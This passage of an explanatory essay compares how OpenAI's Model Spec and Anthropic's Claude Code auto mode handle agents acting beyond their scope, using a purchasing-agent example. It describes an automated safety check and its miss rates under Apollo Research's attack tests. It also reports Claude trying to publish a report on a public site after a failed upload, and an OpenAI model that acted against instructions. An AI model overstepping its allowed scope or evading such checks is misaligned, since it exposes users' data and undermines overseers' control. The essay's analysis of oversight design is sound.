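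Under these instructions, the purchasing agent could either place the order or ask first. The client told it to buy from the approved supplier, and placing the order is a necessary step, so it could go ahead. But OpenAI also wants agents to seek confirmation before a potentially costly action if an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants. The agent would therefore ask if it connected the takeover with the client's wish for secrecy. If it didn't make that connection, it would place the order and still be within its scope.

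If the agent does ask, following the Model Spec would improve its question. The Model Spec says a request to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action should state what information the agent will send, who will receive it, and whether anything about the recipient looks unusual. The agent would then have to tell the office that the order would reach a company owned by the client's main competitor.

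OpenAI introduced the principles on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It has since announced three updates to the Model Spec, the latest in August 2026. All three included small edits, but OpenAI did not announce a change to these two principles in any of them.

### How far the two companies differ

OpenAI explains its preference for written rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Published rules let people tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. They also help when a model can't see the user's whole situation, and they make it respond more consistently to similar requests. OpenAI doesn't expect greater intelligence to make rules unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. The purchasing agent faces a trade-off between secrecy and keeping the production line running,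 and a cleverer agent still wouldn't know which its client cares about more.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a national constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases" and needs rulings to deal with the rest. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. Anthropic keeps some firm rules, so both companies combine rules with judgement. They differ mainly in whether an agent should fall back on rules or judgement in cases that nobody anticipated. Anthropic wants Claude to identify the best possible action, while OpenAI wants an agent to get approval before leaving its scope.

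OpenAI's approach protects the client better against an agent that wrongly believes an exception is justified. It is worse in an emergency when nobody can approve a wider scope, because the Model Spec, unlike California's rule for human agents, has no exception for such cases. The client can make up for this by including emergency measures in the scope from the start.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. It has released tests of how well they comply and reports improvement over time, although it says a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies. Both companies' newest models still asked few questions in *PersonaCUABench*, so a client shouldn't rely on these documents instead of its own trigger for asking.

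### Auto mode's trigger and fallback

Anthropic has built a trigger and a fallback into Claude Code. In auto mode, an automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic reports that when the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

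This trigger doesn't depend on the agent's own doubts, so it can stop an agent that is sure of itself. It also responds to possible harm rather than to novelty, which is harder to detect. But it also raises false alarms. At an earlier version's rate of 0.4%, these alone would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions, so a long session could return to manual approval when nothing was wrong. Three false alarms in a row would be very unlikely unless the agent kept trying similar things, so three blocks in a row are a better sign that the task and the rules conflict, or that the check is wrong about the task.

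Letting the agent look for another way to do a task spares the user many interruptions, but the alternative may be worse. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Similarly, a purchasing agent that couldn't reach its approved supplier might send the client's requirements to an open marketplace. An agent's improvised alternatives therefore need at least as much checking as its original plan.

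The check also needs information about where data is going. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, the check at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure measures the miss rate in everyday work. The client's trigger needs the same kind of context, especially who owns the supplier.

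When control returns to the user, they may approve actions without reading them, as the testers did. The user may be more alert after a series of blocks than after hundreds of routine requests, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this. The user may also be away. Nuro, a company that uses auto mode, runs research agents overnight, and an agent that needed approval at 2 a.m. would probably wait until morning. The delay would waste a night's work but do little other harm.

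### When pausing is not safe

In some situations, an agent can do harm by pausing, even though it takes no action. If the system driving a car on a motorway stops responding, the car keeps moving. Braking hard in the fast lane may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. Slowing down and pulling over is usually a better fallback, but the system then has to keep steering and watching the traffic in the same conditions that made it give up the normal task.

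A ventilator that stopped to wait for a doctor would leave the patient without air, so it should continue with its last settings and sound an alarm. An insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically could return to a fixed rate that a doctor had chosen. If the patient's blood sugar is already too low, even that rate may be dangerous, and the pump should stop. A device may therefore need more than one fallback and a reliable measurement to choose between them.

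Deadlines can make waiting costly too. Suppose one of the orders in the three-policy comparison sets off the trigger, an error costs 1,000, and the office hasn't replied yet. The procedure is wrong for 6 of the 41.4 orders that set off the trigger, so going ahead costs about 145 on average. Apart from the delay, waiting for the office's answer costs about 31, made up of 2 for the question and 29 for the office's mistakes. The agent should therefore wait if the delay costs less than about 114. If it can tell that the order is novel, going ahead costs 500 on average and waiting costs 102, so it should wait if the delay costs less than 398.

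If waiting would stop the production line, at a cost of 600, the agent shouldn't wait in either case. But it may be able to safely buy a week's supply elsewhere for an extra 40 and wait for an answer about the rest. The average cost is then 71 for an order that merely set off the trigger and 142 for one the agent knows to be novel, both lower than the cost of going ahead.

A pause can also leave a job half done. Suppose the agent decides to change suppliers, with the office's approval, and cancels the old order before placing the new one. If somebody stops it in between, or its shutdown timer runs out, the client has no order. Before agents take irreversible steps, OpenAI wants them to prepare for interruptions by making backups, testing the plan without real effects, and recording what they have done and how to reverse it. The purchasing agent could confirm that the new supplier had accepted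 the order before cancelling the old one. The client might briefly have two orders, but somebody could stop the agent at any point without leaving the production line short.

Developers need a way to pause a whole model as well as a single task. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a long-running model that had acted against instructions, and later restored limited access with stronger safeguards.

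### Who should set the fallback

The agent needs a fallback when it doesn't understand the situation, so it is badly placed to choose one on the spot. Someone who knows the consequences of a pause should choose it beforehand. The purchasing office knows how much stock the client has and when the production line will run out, but the company that trained the model doesn't.

Individual users may not be the best people to decide either. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Those users were trying to avoid constant interruptions, and might have kept a safeguard that interrupted them less often. But their choices can affect colleagues and customers who had no say.

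Anthropic shares the decision with administrators and users. It chooses the default, which users on individual plans can change. An organisation's administrators can fix a default for everyone in it or turn auto mode off. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and administrators can add to this list. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, so many more people will depend on a default they didn't choose. It said it would notify the administrators of large organisations before changing their default.

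OpenAI requires its models to work within a scope that has a shutdown timer, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can remove this requirement. Both can override OpenAI's advice on when to ask questions, even implicitly. If two of OpenAI's highest-ranking principles conflict, the model should do nothing. Inaction is a reasonable default for a system that mostly answers questions and edits files, but a poor one for a car or a ventilator. The people at risk from a bad fallback in those machines include passengers, other road users and patients, so the owner shouldn't choose it alone, and manufacturers and regulators should set minimum requirements.

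For the purchasing agent, the model's developer could require a fallback, and the client could decide what it is. The client might write that if the office hasn't replied within four hours and there is less than three days' stock, the agent may buy up to a week's supply from a named reserve supplier. If there is more stock, it should hold the order. The office should also check that the agent can read the stock level correctly, because the choice between buying and holding depends on it.

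A fallback is also a procedure, and an unforeseen event can make it fail too. The competitor that bought the approved supplier may also have bought the reserve one, so the agent should check the emergency order against the same trigger before placing it.
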